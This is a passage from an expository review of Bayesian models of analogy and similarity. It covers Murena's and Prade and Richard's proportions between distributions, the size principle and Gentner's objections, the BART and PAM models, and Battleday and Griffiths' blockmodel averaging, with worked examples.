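Coin tosses provide a simple example. A Beta distribution can represent someone's beliefs about how often a coin lands heads. Beta(1,1) treats every possible frequency as equally probable, and each head adds 1 to the first number while each tail adds 1 to the second. The natural parameters are the two numbers minus 1, so equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the natural parameters. Consider the analogy "Beta(1,1) is to Beta(3,1) as Beta(2,4) is to Beta(4,4)":

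| | Before the two heads | After the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other batch | Beta(1,1) | Beta(3,1) |
| With one head and three tails | Beta(2,4) | Beta(4,4) |

Observing two heads updates Beta(1,1) to Beta(3,1) and Beta(2,4) to Beta(4,4), adding (2,0) to the parameters in both cases. Observing one head and three tails updates Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,4) and Beta(3,1) to Beta(4,4), adding (1,3) in both cases. The analogy is therefore valid.

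The evidence is the same in both rows, but it changes opinion by different amounts. The average estimate of how often the coin lands heads rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in the first row, but only from 1/3 to 1/2 in the second.

### What the definition leaves out

Bayesian updates generally can't be reversed. Someone who starts with Beta(1,1) and sees two heads can't return to Beta(1,1) by seeing two tails, because that leads to Beta(3,3). Murena considered a stricter definition that also required observations that lead back, but rejected it because it would rule out nearly everything. For bell curves, every update reduces the variance, so no two different curves could lead to each other.

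Ignoring direction solves only part of the problem. Beta(3,1) and Beta(1,3) have no link in either direction, because more tosses can only increase the two numbers. If coin tosses are the only observations allowed, "Beta(3,1) is to Beta(1,3) as Beta(3,1) is to Beta(1,3)" is not a valid analogy, which violates reflexivity. Murena proves that another kind of observation can link all Beta distributions, but the proof relies on observations that have zero probability of occurring. Murena treats the decision to allow such observations as a design choice.

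Some analogies also have no answer. If Beta(3,1) is to Beta(1,1) as Beta(2,1) is to D, finding D would require removing two heads from a record that has only one.

For distributions without convenient formulas, Murena offers an approximate method. A program receives samples from A, B and C and searches for two sets of data that would produce the required updates. In a test on bell curves, where the exact answers were known, it found solutions to 1,918 of 3,121 problems. Most of these solutions were close to the exact answer, and the success rate depended mainly on how long the program searched.

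Two Bayesian updates can form an analogy in Murena's sense. Suppose a forecaster in one town sees grey clouds and raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.43, while a forecaster in a wetter town sees the same clouds and raises it from 0.5 to 0.75. The clouds are three times as likely on rainy days as on dry ones, so they triple the odds of rain in both towns. Then 0.2 is to 0.43 as 0.5 is to 0.75, provided that some other observation links 0.2 with 0.5.

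Nearly any update can be part of an analogy like this. But the first forecaster can update without knowing that the second town exists. Murena's theorem gives the conditions under which two updates are alike, but it doesn't show that updating consists of comparing them.

### Comparing probabilities without updating

Prade and Richard's proposal, from June 2026, compares the probabilities directly, without asking what evidence could turn one distribution into another. In their arithmetic version, the difference between A and B must equal the difference between C and D for every outcome. One of their examples has three outcomes:

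| Distribution | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The probability of the first outcome rises by 0.2 and those of the other two fall by 0.1 each, both from A to B and from C to D. Applying this rule to the forecasters would raise the second town's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 that Bayes' rule gives.

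The two proposals differ more when the probabilities are extreme. If A is (0.7, 0.3), B is (0.3, 0.7) and C is (0.2, 0.8), the arithmetic rule makes D equal to (−0.2, 1.2), which isn't a probability distribution. Murena's rule gives about (0.04, 0.96), because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 1. Prade and Richard also considered requiring equal ratios without rescaling, but the results don't always add up to 1 (the totals in their two examples are about 0.99 and 1.12).

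They also define a stricter version that requires both equal differences and equal ratios. For each outcome, either A must equal B and C equal D, or A must equal C and B equal D, which allows very little variety. Murena criticises an earlier paper by Prade and Richard for relying on this double requirement and for using nothing specific to probability. The first criticism doesn't apply to the arithmetic version.

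If four distributions form an arithmetic proportion, so do the probabilities calculated from them for any event, such as getting either of the first two outcomes. Murena's definition doesn't guarantee this. The arithmetic version therefore seems better suited to comparing frequencies in different populations, and Murena's to comparing how people revise their beliefs.

Prade and Richard tested the arithmetic version on 100,000 film ratings. They asked, for example, whether men's ratings differ from women's in the same way among people aged 25–34 as among those aged 35–44. The mismatch was 0.013, where 0 is a perfect proportion. Comparing educators with executives in the same two age groups gave 0.138, a much worse fit. They found a similar mix of good fits and exceptions in data on the severity of American traffic accidents, and concluded that the proportions tend to hold when the groups are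 large.

With five possible ratings, the mismatch can't exceed 0.4, so a score of 0.138 is about a third of the maximum. A low score can also occur without an interesting analogy, because four groups that rated films in much the same way would score close to 0.

Both proposals have a more basic limitation. As Lu and colleagues point out, the format of a four-term analogy already maps A to C and B to D. The only question left is whether the two relations are alike. A learner comparing water with heat has to find the mapping first. Solving for D produces a fourth distribution, but it doesn't produce correspondences between parts or a causal claim.

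Prade and Richard likewise distinguish their approach from structure mapping. Translating Bayesian inference into analogy in the strict sense would require showing that every Bayesian inference matches relations between two situations. A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule to predict one town's weather from its sky appears to be a counterexample.

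## Why relations count, how they are learned and how they are matched

A Bayesian model can always reproduce people's preference for shared relations by giving relational hypotheses higher priors, but that only restates the preference. To explain it, the model would have to derive it from assumptions that don't mention relations. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths proposed such a derivation in 2001. Researchers have also built Bayesian models of how people learn relations and how they match one set of relations to another.

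### The size principle

Suppose a computer picks a set of numbers between 1 and 100, such as the even numbers or the squares, and shows a learner a few random members. The learner sees 60, 80 and 30. All three are multiples of ten, a set with 10 members, but they also fit the hypothesis that the set contains every number from 1 to 100.

If a set *h* has |*h*| members, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/|*h*|. The likelihood of *n* independent draws, as long as they all belong to *h*, is therefore

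$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{\,n}}$$

The probability of drawing the three numbers is one in a thousand if the set is the multiples of ten, and one in a million if it is all 100 numbers. Before the learner takes priors into account, the ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favor of the smaller set. After the first number, it was only 10 to 1.

This is the size principle, under which hypotheses that fit the examples gain more support the fewer cases they cover. It holds only if the examples are drawn from the set itself. If the learner had picked the numbers and the computer had confirmed that they belonged, every hypothesis that fit the answers would have the same likelihood.

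The same reasoning leads to a measure of similarity. Treat each feature as the set of things that have it, and ask how probable it is that a new property of *x* is also a property of *y*. The answer is

$$\frac{\text{total weight of the features that } x \text{ and } y \text{ share}}{\text{total weight of all the features of } x}$$

where the weight of a feature is its prior divided by the number of things that have it. Rare features therefore count for more.

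Some relations are rare in this sense. If there are ten kinds of shape, 1,000 different stacks of three shapes are possible. Of these, 100 have a triangle on top, 10 have three identical shapes, and 720 have three different shapes. With equal priors, "all the same" gets ten times the weight of "triangle on top", which gets about seven times the weight of "all different". When Tenenbaum and Griffiths informally surveyed ten people, nine thought a stack was more like one that was also "all the same" than one that shared its triangle. But eight of another ten thought a stack was more like one that shared its triangle than one that was also "all different".

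This is a real explanation, because the formula has no term for relations, yet it predicts when people should prefer a relation to a feature and when they should not. Researchers could test one of these predictions. With only three kinds of shape, 9 stacks have a triangle on top and 6 have three different shapes, so people who know this should start to prefer "all different".

Twenty answers are very little evidence, but the principle has some support elsewhere. In an analysis of how similar people find the digits 0 to 9, smaller groups of digits, such as the powers of two, tended to have larger weights (a correlation of −0.83 across eight groups). *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* reports that a more direct test on varied datasets also supported the principle.

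However, the size principle weighs hypotheses but doesn't supply them. The set "multiples of ten except 20 and 70" has only eight members, so it makes 60, 80 and 30 almost twice as likely as the multiples of ten do. People ignore it, presumably because its prior is tiny. Lee (2001), in *Extending Bayesian concept learning to deal with representational complexity and adaptation*, argued that the approach needs measures of complexity to control the flexibility that allows such hypotheses. A relation such as "all the same" can count for a lot only if the learner already treats it as a candidate. The size principle can therefore help explain why some relations outweigh some features, but only if we assume that people consider relations.

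### Gentner's objection

Gentner thinks rarity is the wrong explanation even for the weights. *Exhuming similarity* (Gentner, 2002) points out that causal relations are everywhere in human reasoning, yet people weight them very heavily in analogies. Language seems to pose the same problem, because people use a few common relational words very broadly and many rarer object words quite specifically. If specificity determined the weights, objects should usually outweigh relations.

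To test this, Gentner asked people whether a blacksmith repairing a horseshoe was more like a blacksmith having lunch or an electrician repairing a heater. Of the 19 people, 15 chose the electrician, even though blacksmiths are rarer than repairs.

A defender of the size principle could reply that the blacksmith and the electrician are both skilled workers repairing something that belongs to their trade, and that few situations fit that whole description, not just the repairing. This may be right, but someone has to choose the description before counting the situations that fit it, and with enough freedom in that choice, the principle could fit either answer.

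Rarity doesn't explain systematicity either. Relations that belong to one causal system tend to occur together, so three of them will appear together in more situations than three unrelated relations that are individually just as common. If only rarity mattered, the unrelated relations should count for more. A Bayesian would have to get the preference for connected systems from the prior.

Gentner also objects that no single set of weights could be right, because surface resemblance matters more when people search memory than when they compare two things side by side.

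The direction of similarity is another problem. People judge Nepal to be more similar to China than China is to Nepal, as they do with North Korea. Suppose they know eight features of China and four of Nepal, of which three are shared, and all the features have equal weight. The formula puts Nepal's similarity to China at 3/8 when China is *x*, and China's similarity to Nepal at 3/4 when Nepal is *x*, which is the opposite of how people judge them. Tenenbaum and Griffiths had allowed that similarity might depend on generalising in either direction, or in both. This avoids the error, but the theory no longer predicts which direction people will favour.

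In *Some specifics about generalization*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) replied to their critics by clarifying the scope of the size principle and outlining variants of their framework that could cover further phenomena. They also argued that a rational statistical approach contributes something that models of representations and processes cannot. Such variants might well handle Gentner's cases, but if memory, comparison and direction each need a different one, the weight given to relations no longer follows from rarity alone.

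Gentner would rather reverse the order of explanation. Bayesian theories don't explain how people arrive at their hypotheses, and people might do so by comparing things. Someone who compares the blacksmith with the electrician could form the idea of a skilled worker mending something, then use Bayes' rule to decide how much to trust it. On this view, analogy and Bayesian inference would be compatible as two stages of thinking rather than as two descriptions of one process.

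### Similarity as a common origin

Kemp, Bernstein and Tenenbaum (2005), in *A Generative Theory of Similarity*, tried to derive which features matter from knowledge of how things come about. In their theory, two things are similar to the extent that the same process seems to have produced both. Suppose someone discovers a nutritious mushroom and later finds two more, one of a different size and the other of a different colour. The one of a different size should seem more similar to the original, because mushrooms grow, and their final size depends on sunlight and soil.

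The measure compares two hypotheses about a pair of things, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\log\frac{P(s_1,s_2\mid \text{one process})}{P(s_1,s_2\mid \text{two independent processes})}$$

Nobody knows which process was at work, so each probability is an average over the possible processes, weighted by their priors. Statisticians call such an average the model evidence. The ratio determines the probability of a common origin once the two hypotheses have priors. If the priors are equal and the ratio is 3, for example, that probability is 0.75.

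The formula again gives rare features more weight when it is applied to simple features. Suppose each process has its own unknown rate of producing a feature. If the rate has a Beta(1,9) prior, the feature occurs in a tenth of things on average, and finding it in both members of a pair multiplies the odds that the same process produced both by about 1.82. With a Beta(5,5) prior, the feature occurs in half of things on average, and finding it in both multiplies the odds by only 1.09. Finding the feature in only one member multiplies the odds by 0.91 under either prior.

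Kemp and colleagues showed that this is a version of Tversky's theory of similarity. Tversky left the feature weights free, but here they follow from beliefs about how common the features are. Another special case is the theory that two things are similar if it takes few operations to transform one into the other.

Kemp and colleagues also admit that all three theories have the same expressive power. Someone completely free to choose the features, transformations or processes could fit any set of judgments with any of the theories. The researchers therefore ask which theory needs the least contrived choices, and they expect the answer to vary from case to case.

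They compared two of the theories in an experiment with rows of coloured squares. People saw one row and chose which of two others was more similar to it. One option could be made from the first row in a few operations, such as inserting a square, deleting one or swapping the colours. The other was more likely to have come from the same random process as the first row. This process was a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states that each tend to produce certain colours.

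For example, one process tended to produce alternating runs of several white squares and several black ones. Adding a lone black square to the middle of a white run takes one operation, but this process would rarely produce the resulting row. It could easily produce a row with runs of different lengths. On the five problems that Kemp and colleagues present in detail, at least 9 of the 12 subjects chose the row with the more plausible common origin.

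These results favour the generative theory over one particular list of equally weighted operations, but they don't rule out a better list. The definition of similarity is Bayesian throughout, although Kemp and colleagues used the single most probable process in place of each average to make the calculation manageable in the experiment.

### Relational rules from one example

A generating process can also be a rule about relations, such as the rule that the lines of a sonnet must rhyme in a certain pattern. *Abstraction and relational learning* (Kemp and Jern, 2009) presents a model that infers such rules, called schemata. Each schema is a sentence in formal logic. For example, one schema for groups of cards that each show a figure is that if one figure is smaller than another, it is also lower on every other dimension.

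The prior favours short sentences. It is proportional to 0.8 raised to the power of the sentence's length, so each extra symbol reduces it by a fifth. The likelihood assumes that an example is drawn at random from all the groups that fit the schema. This leads to the size principle: a schema that fits a tenth as many groups as another gains a factor of ten in likelihood from a single example, so it can be about ten symbols longer and still have about the same posterior probability.

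In the first experiment, 18 adults saw groups of three cards, each group liked by a different alien. The figures on the cards varied in colour, size and the position of a ball. For each alien, the subjects picked which of two new groups it would also like, then made another group it would like. The model calculated how probable it was that each new group shared a schema with the example, and in 9 of the 10 problems the group it rated more probable was also the more popular choice. The exception was the problem whose rule was that all three cards matched on some dimension, no matter which. Kemp and Jern suggest that rules about "some dimension" may be harder for people than the model's prior implies.

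The subjects could also match relations between relations. If two dimensions increased together in the example, the subjects tended to choose a group in which two dimensions increased together, even when they weren't the same two dimensions. Gentner had helped establish this result in earlier work, where it served as evidence that people learn by comparing examples. Kemp and Jern show that a model can reproduce it by inferring an abstract rule, without mapping one group onto another.

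Kemp and Jern think that learning from one example is a particular problem for theories based on comparison. A person who has seen only one sonnet has no second sonnet to compare it with, but might still be able to write one. In their second experiment, people saw a single group of cards, worked out what a missing card should be and made new groups of their own. Kemp and Jern conclude that one example can be enough to learn a relational category.

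Gentner could reply that people can still compare the lines of one sonnet with each other, or the cards in one group. The experiments show that people don't need two examples of a category, but not that they can do without comparison.

This model's inference is Bayesian, with an explicit prior, a likelihood and a sum over schemata. But the model doesn't explain why people care about relations. Kemp and Jern built "equal to", "less than" and "greater than" into its language, along with templates for 1,568 basic rules, which combine into about a million more. Because the language has symbols for relations, relational rules are short and so have high priors. The model does explain how someone who already has these relational concepts could choose the right rule so quickly.

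### How BART learns what "larger" means

BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations) is an attempt to learn relations without building them in. Hongjing Lu, Dawn Chen and Keith Holyoak published it in 2012, and Chen's *Bayesian Models of Learning and Reasoning with Relations* (2014) describes it at length. BART learns comparative relations between animals, such as "larger" and "fiercer", from descriptions of individual animals that mention no relations.

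The researchers tried describing the animals in three ways. The simplest gave each animal four numbers, taken from people's ratings of its size, speed, fierceness and intelligence. Another recorded how often people had mentioned each of more than 750 features when describing the animal. The most opaque used a list of numbers that a program had extracted from a large body of text, and none of these numbers obviously corresponded to size or fierceness.

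To learn "larger", BART receives pairs such as elephant and hippo, in which the first animal is larger than the second. It puts the two descriptions end to end to form one list of numbers, *x*, and learns a weight for each number. The probability that the relation *R* holds is

$$P(R \mid x, w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

where *w*·*x* is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. Suppose the only weights that matter are +1 for the first animal's size and −1 for the second's. If an elephant has a size of 5 and a fox has a size of 2, the sum is 3 and the probability that the elephant is larger is 0.95. If a bear has a size of 3, the probability that it is larger than the fox is only 0.73. BART is thus more certain when the animals differ more, and people and monkeys likewise find such comparisons easier.

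BART learns a probability distribution over weights rather than a single set of them. It starts with a prior and uses Bayes' rule to update it with each example. The prior has to be good, because there are hundreds of weights and at most a couple of hundred examples, all of them positive.

BART gets this prior from simpler concepts. It first learns "large" from the 20 largest animals, "small" from the 20 smallest, and six similar concepts for the other dimensions. When it starts learning a new relation, it finds which concept best separates the first animal in each pair from the second. For "larger", this should be "large", so the weights BART learned for "large" become the starting point for "larger". Children also seem to learn words like "big" before words like "bigger".

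BART can then solve analogies between relations, such as "larger is to smaller as fiercer is to meeker". The weights for "larger" concern size and those for "fiercer" concern fierceness, so BART reorders the features in each pair of relations by importance and compares the resulting patterns. In the simplest case, "larger" and "smaller" have opposite weights on one dimension, and so do "fiercer" and "meeker". "Fiercer" and "slower" don't match this pattern, because their main weights are on different dimensions.

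With the four ratings, BART was nearly perfect, both at judging new pairs of animals and at solving analogies. This isn't very surprising, since one of the ratings is size. BART was still excellent with the 750 features, and reliable but imperfect with the numbers from text. The last result is the most impressive, because BART had to find which combinations of those numbers carried information about size. Chen later extended BART so that it could infer that A is larger than C if A is larger than B and B is larger than C. The extended version could also predict which animals people name when asked for one smaller than a dog.

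Only part of BART is Bayesian. It learns the weights by applying Bayes' rule, but it chooses its starting concept by a simple vote among the training pairs, and it solves analogies by comparing patterns of weights. BART also needs someone to label which pairs are examples of which relation. Its success with comparisons between animals doesn't show that the same method could learn a relation such as "cause", which isn't a difference along a dimension.

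### How PAM matches two networks

In *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks*, Lu, Ichien and Holyoak use a later version of BART to prepare the input for PAM, their program for finding mappings. This version starts with word representations from Word2vec, which represents each word as a list of 300 numbers learned from news articles. BART learns 135 relations, such as "part of" and "opposite of", from labelled pairs of words and derives the converse of each, for a total of 270. For any new pair of words, it estimates the probability that each relation holds and the probability that the first word plays the first role in that relation.

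PAM turns each situation into a network. Every important word is a node, which carries its Word2vec numbers, and every link between two words carries the 540 numbers from BART. If *i* and *j* are words in the source and *i′* and *j′* are words in the target, PAM looks for the mapping that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j,i',j'} m_{ii'}\,m_{jj'}\,S(A_{ij},A_{i'j'}) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i,i'} m_{ii'}\,S(A_{ii},A_{i'i'}) \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i,i'} m_{ii'}\log m_{ii'}$$

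Here *m*ᵢᵢ′ is the strength of the match between *i* and *i′*, from 0 to 1, and *S* measures how similar two lists of numbers are. The first two terms are the similarity score for relations and words, and α sets how much the words count. The last term is highest when every match strength is 0 or 1. The strengths for each word must add up to 1.

Suppose the source is "weapon, gun, rifle" and the target is "mammal, dog, beagle". The relation between weapon and gun fits mammal and dog, but it also fits dog and beagle, since in each case the second thing is a kind of the first. PAM resolves the ambiguity by using all three words, because only "mammal" includes both of the others.

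PAM begins by matching every word equally to every other. It then calculates how much support each match gets from the rest, strengthens the better ones, rescales the strengths so that they add up to 1, and repeats these steps 500 times. As β rises, a given difference in support has a larger effect on the strengths. For example, if two rival matches have support of 2 and 1, their strengths are 0.73 and 0.27 when β is 1, but 0.99 and 0.01 when β is 5.

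Lu and colleagues present the last term of the objective as a Bayesian prior in favour of one-to-one mappings. According to the formula, this prior should be strongest when β is small, but that is when the program spreads its matches most widely. The updating rule fits an objective in which the last term has the opposite sign. Because the prior has this problem and a similarity score is used as the likelihood, the matching itself isn't really Bayesian.

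The clearest Bayesian step is when BART learns its relations. But Lu and colleagues raise even these probabilities to the fifth power before comparing them, because this fits human judgments better. It turns 0.9 into 0.59 and 0.5 into 0.03.

### How well PAM fits people

Lu and colleagues gave problems like the one about weapons and mammals to more than 1,200 people, who got all three matches right 74% of the time. PAM got them all right 83% of the time, and a program that used the same relations but tried every possible mapping did so 69% of the time. PAM probably did better because it gives more weight to distinctive relations than to ones that resemble many others. This weighting resembles the size principle, though Lu and colleagues don't derive it from a likelihood.

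PAM also made some of the same mistakes as people. In problems about categories, both did worst on the middle word, such as "gun". In problems about a part, an object and its location, such as "fin, fish, ocean", both did worst on the part.

A test on 20 scientific analogies and metaphors, such as the atom and the solar system, shows less clearly how much relations contribute. PAM matched 85% of the words correctly and people matched 88%, but PAM still matched 77% when it used only the meanings of the words, without relations. Some matches were very easy. For example, "attracts" and "revolves" appeared in the lists for both the atom and the solar system.

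Relations mattered more in a well-known pair of stories. In one, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads. In the other, a doctor can destroy a tumour by aiming many weak rays at it. PAM found all seven main correspondences between the stories, but only four when it ran without relations and three when it ran without word meanings. The researchers had to change "general" to "commander", so that the program wouldn't confuse the noun with the adjective, and add the facts that the commander controls the army and the doctor uses the rays. Most earlier programs required more handwork than this, but Hofstadter's complaint that people do part of the job in advance still partly applies.

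The same stories bear on Gentner's point about memory. In an experiment by the psychologist Mark Keane, 88% of people who had read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour remembered the story when they later faced the doctor's problem, compared with 12% of those who had read about a general. Once reminded, about 86% of both groups found the solution. PAM found the right correspondences for both stories but gave the surgeon story a higher overall score, 2.22 against 1.67. So, at least in this case, one set of weights can make a story harder to retrieve without making it harder to map.

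Webb and colleagues also tested visiPAM, PAM's visual extension, on pairs of animal photographs. Given a part of one animal, it had to find the corresponding part of the other. It got 63% right, compared with 47% for a neural network trained on 37,330 problems of this kind. VisiPAM had no training in matching, though its vision system had learned from other images. Its accuracy fell to 56% without the spatial relations and to 48% without the appearance of the parts. It often mismatched left and right feet, and it did badly with aeroplanes, which can appear at almost any angle.

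Lu and colleagues also used PAM to question whether higher-order relations are necessary. In an experiment by Gentner and Cecile Toupin, children acted out a story with toy animals, then repeated it with different animals. In one version, a seal was jealous and didn't want its friend the penguin to play with anyone else, which explained why it later became angry. In the other, the seal was strong, so its anger had no obvious cause. Children did better with the jealous seal, and Gentner and Toupin attributed this to the causal relations that held the story together.

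PAM showed the same advantage without representing any causal relations between events. However, its two inputs differed only in that one contained the extra keyword "jealous", so PAM might have benefited from the extra information rather than from anything like a coherent story. An experiment could test this by adding an equally distinctive word that explains nothing.

The older children relied less on whether the animals looked alike and benefited more from the coherent story. Lu and colleagues reproduced this by setting α to 2 for children aged 4–6 and to 1 for those aged 8–10, so that word meanings counted for less in the older group. For the problems about weapons and mammals, they set α to 0.1 because that gave the most accurate mappings. PAM can therefore represent a growing preference for relations, but the researchers have to set the strength of that preference, and the model doesn't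 explain why it grows.

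## Combining many remembered situations

PAM and SME each compare one source with one target, but someone facing a new situation often remembers several earlier ones that might help. Battleday and Griffiths describe a graduate who has a problem on the first day of a new job and must choose a colleague to ask. The graduate has seen a few colleagues talking to each other, and remembers how classrooms and weekend jobs worked. Knowing who goes to whom, and about what, is more useful for finding someone who can answer a technical question than knowing who has a friendly smile.

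Their model is probably the fullest attempt to express analogy directly as Bayesian inference. Each remembered situation yields a prediction about the new one, and the learner averages the predictions, giving more weight to the situations that fit better.

### Storing a situation as classes and counts

The model stores each situation as a stochastic blockmodel, a kind of network model that the statistician Paul Holland and colleagues described in 1983. A blockmodel sorts objects into classes and assumes that the chance of two objects interacting depends only on their classes. *A probabilistic model of theory formation* (2010) gives the example of a child playing with metal objects that all look the same. Some pairs exert a force on each other and others do nothing. The child eventually works out that there are three classes, with these probabilities of interacting:

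| | Magnets | Magnetic objects | Non-magnetic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Magnets** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Magnetic objects** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Non-magnetic objects** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty such objects form 190 pairs. The blockmodel replaces a list of all 190 results with 20 class labels and six probabilities, one for each combination of classes. Statisticians use the same method to find unknown groups in networks of people, as in *Stochastic Gradient Variational Bayes in the Stochastic Blockmodel* (2024).

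After leaving a situation, Battleday and Griffiths's learner keeps only a summary of it. The summary records how many objects were in each class, how often objects from each pair of classes interacted, and how often they didn't, but not what the objects looked like. Unlike the stored examples in Shi and colleagues' account, these summaries are patterns of relations, so using them comes much closer to analogy in the strict sense.

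### Sorting new objects into remembered classes

A new situation contains new objects, and the learner doesn't know which remembered class each one belongs to. In outline, the model treats the new situation as if the remembered one had generated it:

$$\pi \sim \text{Dirichlet}(f), \qquad z_i \sim \text{Categorical}(\pi)$$

$$\eta_{ab} \sim \text{Beta}(u_{ab}, \bar{u}_{ab}), \qquad r_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\eta_{z_i z_j})$$

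The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". In the first line, the Dirichlet distribution assigns probabilities to the possible shares π of objects in each class. The remembered class sizes *f* make shares similar to the old ones more probable. New object *i* belongs to class *z*ᵢ, which is more likely to be a larger class.

The second line covers interactions. The probability that an object in class *a* interacts with one in class *b* is η with the subscript *ab*. Its Beta distribution depends on the remembered counts of interactions, *u*, and of failures to interact, *ū*. If 9 of 10 past pairs interacted, the average estimate is 0.9. If 90 of 100 did, the estimate is the same but harder to change. One more failure lowers the first estimate to 0.82 but the second only to 0.89. (If a count is zero, a small number must be added to that count for the Beta distribution to work.) The Bernoulli distribution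 is a single toss of a weighted coin, which determines whether objects *i* and *j* interact.

Suppose a learner remembers two boxes of toys. The first contained equal numbers of magnets and plastic pieces. Two magnets interacted with probability 0.9, and any other pair with probability 0.1. The second contained equal numbers of plugs and sockets. A plug and a socket interacted with probability 0.9, and two of the same kind with probability 0.1. We treat all these numbers as fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

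The learner opens a third box and finds that two unfamiliar toys, X and Y, interact. If the box is like the first one, there are four equally probable ways to sort X and Y into magnets and plastic. The probability that they interact is 0.9 if both are magnets and 0.1 in the other three cases, so the model evidence for the first box is the average, 0.3. The evidence for the second box is 0.5, because two of the four ways make one toy a plug and the other a socket. If the priors are equal, the posterior for the first box is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38.

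Then a third toy, Z, interacts with both X and Y. Three magnets can easily do this, but among any three plugs and sockets, at least two must be of the same kind. The evidence from all three interactions is 0.095 for the first box and 0.061 for the second, and the posterior for the first box rises to 0.61. The learner now favours the magnets because of the pattern of interactions, without considering what the toys look like.

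### Averaging the predictions

Let *R* stand for the interactions observed so far and *r* for one that the learner hasn't observed. The model combines the remembered situations *M*₁ to *M*ₖ using the formula

$$P(r \mid R) = \sum_{k} P(r \mid R, M_k)\,P(M_k \mid R), \qquad P(M_k \mid R) \propto P(R \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)$$

Statisticians call this model averaging. It has the same form as the earlier sum over mappings, but each term now corresponds to a whole remembered situation. Each situation's prediction is already an average over the ways of sorting the new objects.

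For example, suppose that two remembered situations have equal priors, and that the model evidence is 0.8 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Their posteriors are 8/9 and 1/9. If the first gives a new interaction a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05, the combined prediction is (8/9 × 0.95) + (1/9 × 0.05), or 0.85. A learner who used only the best source would predict 0.95.

The priors can reflect how often the learner has met each structure. If the learner had met the first structure twice and the second once, the first would have twice the prior, and the prediction would rise to about 0.90. Holyoak and the psychologist Mary Gick found that people solve a problem more often after reading a story with a similar structure. The main new prediction of Battleday and Griffiths's model is that a second experience with the same structure should strengthen that structure's influence.

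### When to build a new theory

Sometimes nothing in memory fits, and the learner has to work out new classes and the laws connecting them. This is difficult because each depends on the other. The child with the identical metal objects doesn't know which ones are magnets or how magnets behave, and knowing either would make it easy to find out the other.

Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2006), in *Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model*, proposed the Infinite Relational Model to learn both at once. It starts with a prior over every possible way of sorting the objects and every possible table of interactions, then updates that prior with Bayes' rule. They applied it to kinship systems and political data, among other things. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a medical example in which the model received terms such as "lung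 cancer", "ammonia" and "fever", along with statements about which ones cause or affect which others. It found the categories and the laws between them without any labels.

The model doesn't need to know the number of classes in advance. *Non-parametric Bayesian modeling of complex networks* (2013) derives this feature by starting with a blockmodel that has a fixed number of classes and letting that number grow without limit. With *K* classes, the probability that the next object joins a class with *n*ₐ members, after *n* objects have been sorted, is

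$$\frac{n_a + \gamma/K}{n + \gamma}$$

where γ is a positive number that controls how readily new classes appear. As *K* grows, γ/*K* shrinks to nothing, so the probability of joining that class becomes *n*ₐ/(*n* + γ). These probabilities don't quite add up to 1 across the occupied classes. The remainder, γ/(*n* + γ), is the probability that the object starts a new class. If γ is 1 and four objects are already in classes of three and one, the next object joins the larger class with a probability of 3/5, joins the smaller with a probability of 1/5, and starts a third class with a probability of 1/5. This is only the prior, which the observed interactions can override.

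Battleday and Griffiths include the Infinite Relational Model in their average as another option alongside the remembered situations. This implies that a remembered structure should dominate early in learning because it already makes definite predictions. As data accumulate, a theory built for the new situation should take over if the old structure fits imperfectly.

Suppose a remembered structure gives each observation a probability of 0.8. A new theory gives 0.5 to each of the first ten observations, while the learner is still working out the classes, and 0.95 to each one after that. With equal priors, the remembered structure is 110 times as probable as the new theory after ten observations. Each later observation shifts the odds slightly towards the new theory, which becomes the more probable of the two after 38 observations in total. Battleday and Griffiths connect this shift to what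 they call the "analogical shift conjecture", which they credit to Gentner, and to research on how novices become experts.

### The simulations of 2020

Battleday and Griffiths tested this shift in the first version of their paper (2020), using computer simulations and no human subjects. They compared a learner that relied on stored systems with one that used only the Infinite Relational Model. Both had to predict missing links in 30-item networks, some random and others based on Wikipedia.

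The learner with stored systems did better when it had seen little of the new network, though neither learner did well with very few observations. About five stored systems were enough to match the Infinite Relational Model on random networks, and about two on networks from Wikipedia. A learner that combined both methods beat either one alone, but Battleday and Griffiths chose the weight of the new theory after seeing which value worked best.

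The shift towards the new theory was weaker than expected. It appeared as data accumulated when the combined learner had only a few stored systems, but Battleday and Griffiths admitted that it wasn't very striking. They suspected that networks of 30 items were too simple to need new theories, since a few stored examples already covered most of the patterns. Some successful "analogies" were quite crude. For instance, a stored system could do well just because its items mostly linked to others in the same class, as they did in the new network. The method for estimating model evidence was also known to be unstable.

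### The block games

The current version, which cites work from 2023, replaces the simulations with a preregistered online experiment. The experiment tests whether repeated experience with a structure influences people as the model predicts, not whether they shift from analogy to theory.

The 600 subjects played toy factory workers who checked that computer games worked. They earned money for each game they approved and a bonus for understanding how it worked. Each game contained coloured, labelled squares. When a subject moved two squares together, one or both might light up. Subjects could first move the squares around for as long as they liked. The squares then stayed still while the subjects judged whether particular pairs would interact.

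Only the training games came with diagrams of their structure. Three groups of 200 had seen the test game's structure zero times, once or twice during training. The researchers could change the colours without changing the structure, so they could separate the effect of familiar relations from that of familiar appearances.

In the first round of the test, subjects hadn't yet seen every combination of colours interact, so they had to guess some of the answers. Their judgments gave a score between −16 and 16 for how strongly they expected the test structure. As predicted, subjects who had encountered the structure before expected it more strongly, and the effect grew with the number of encounters.

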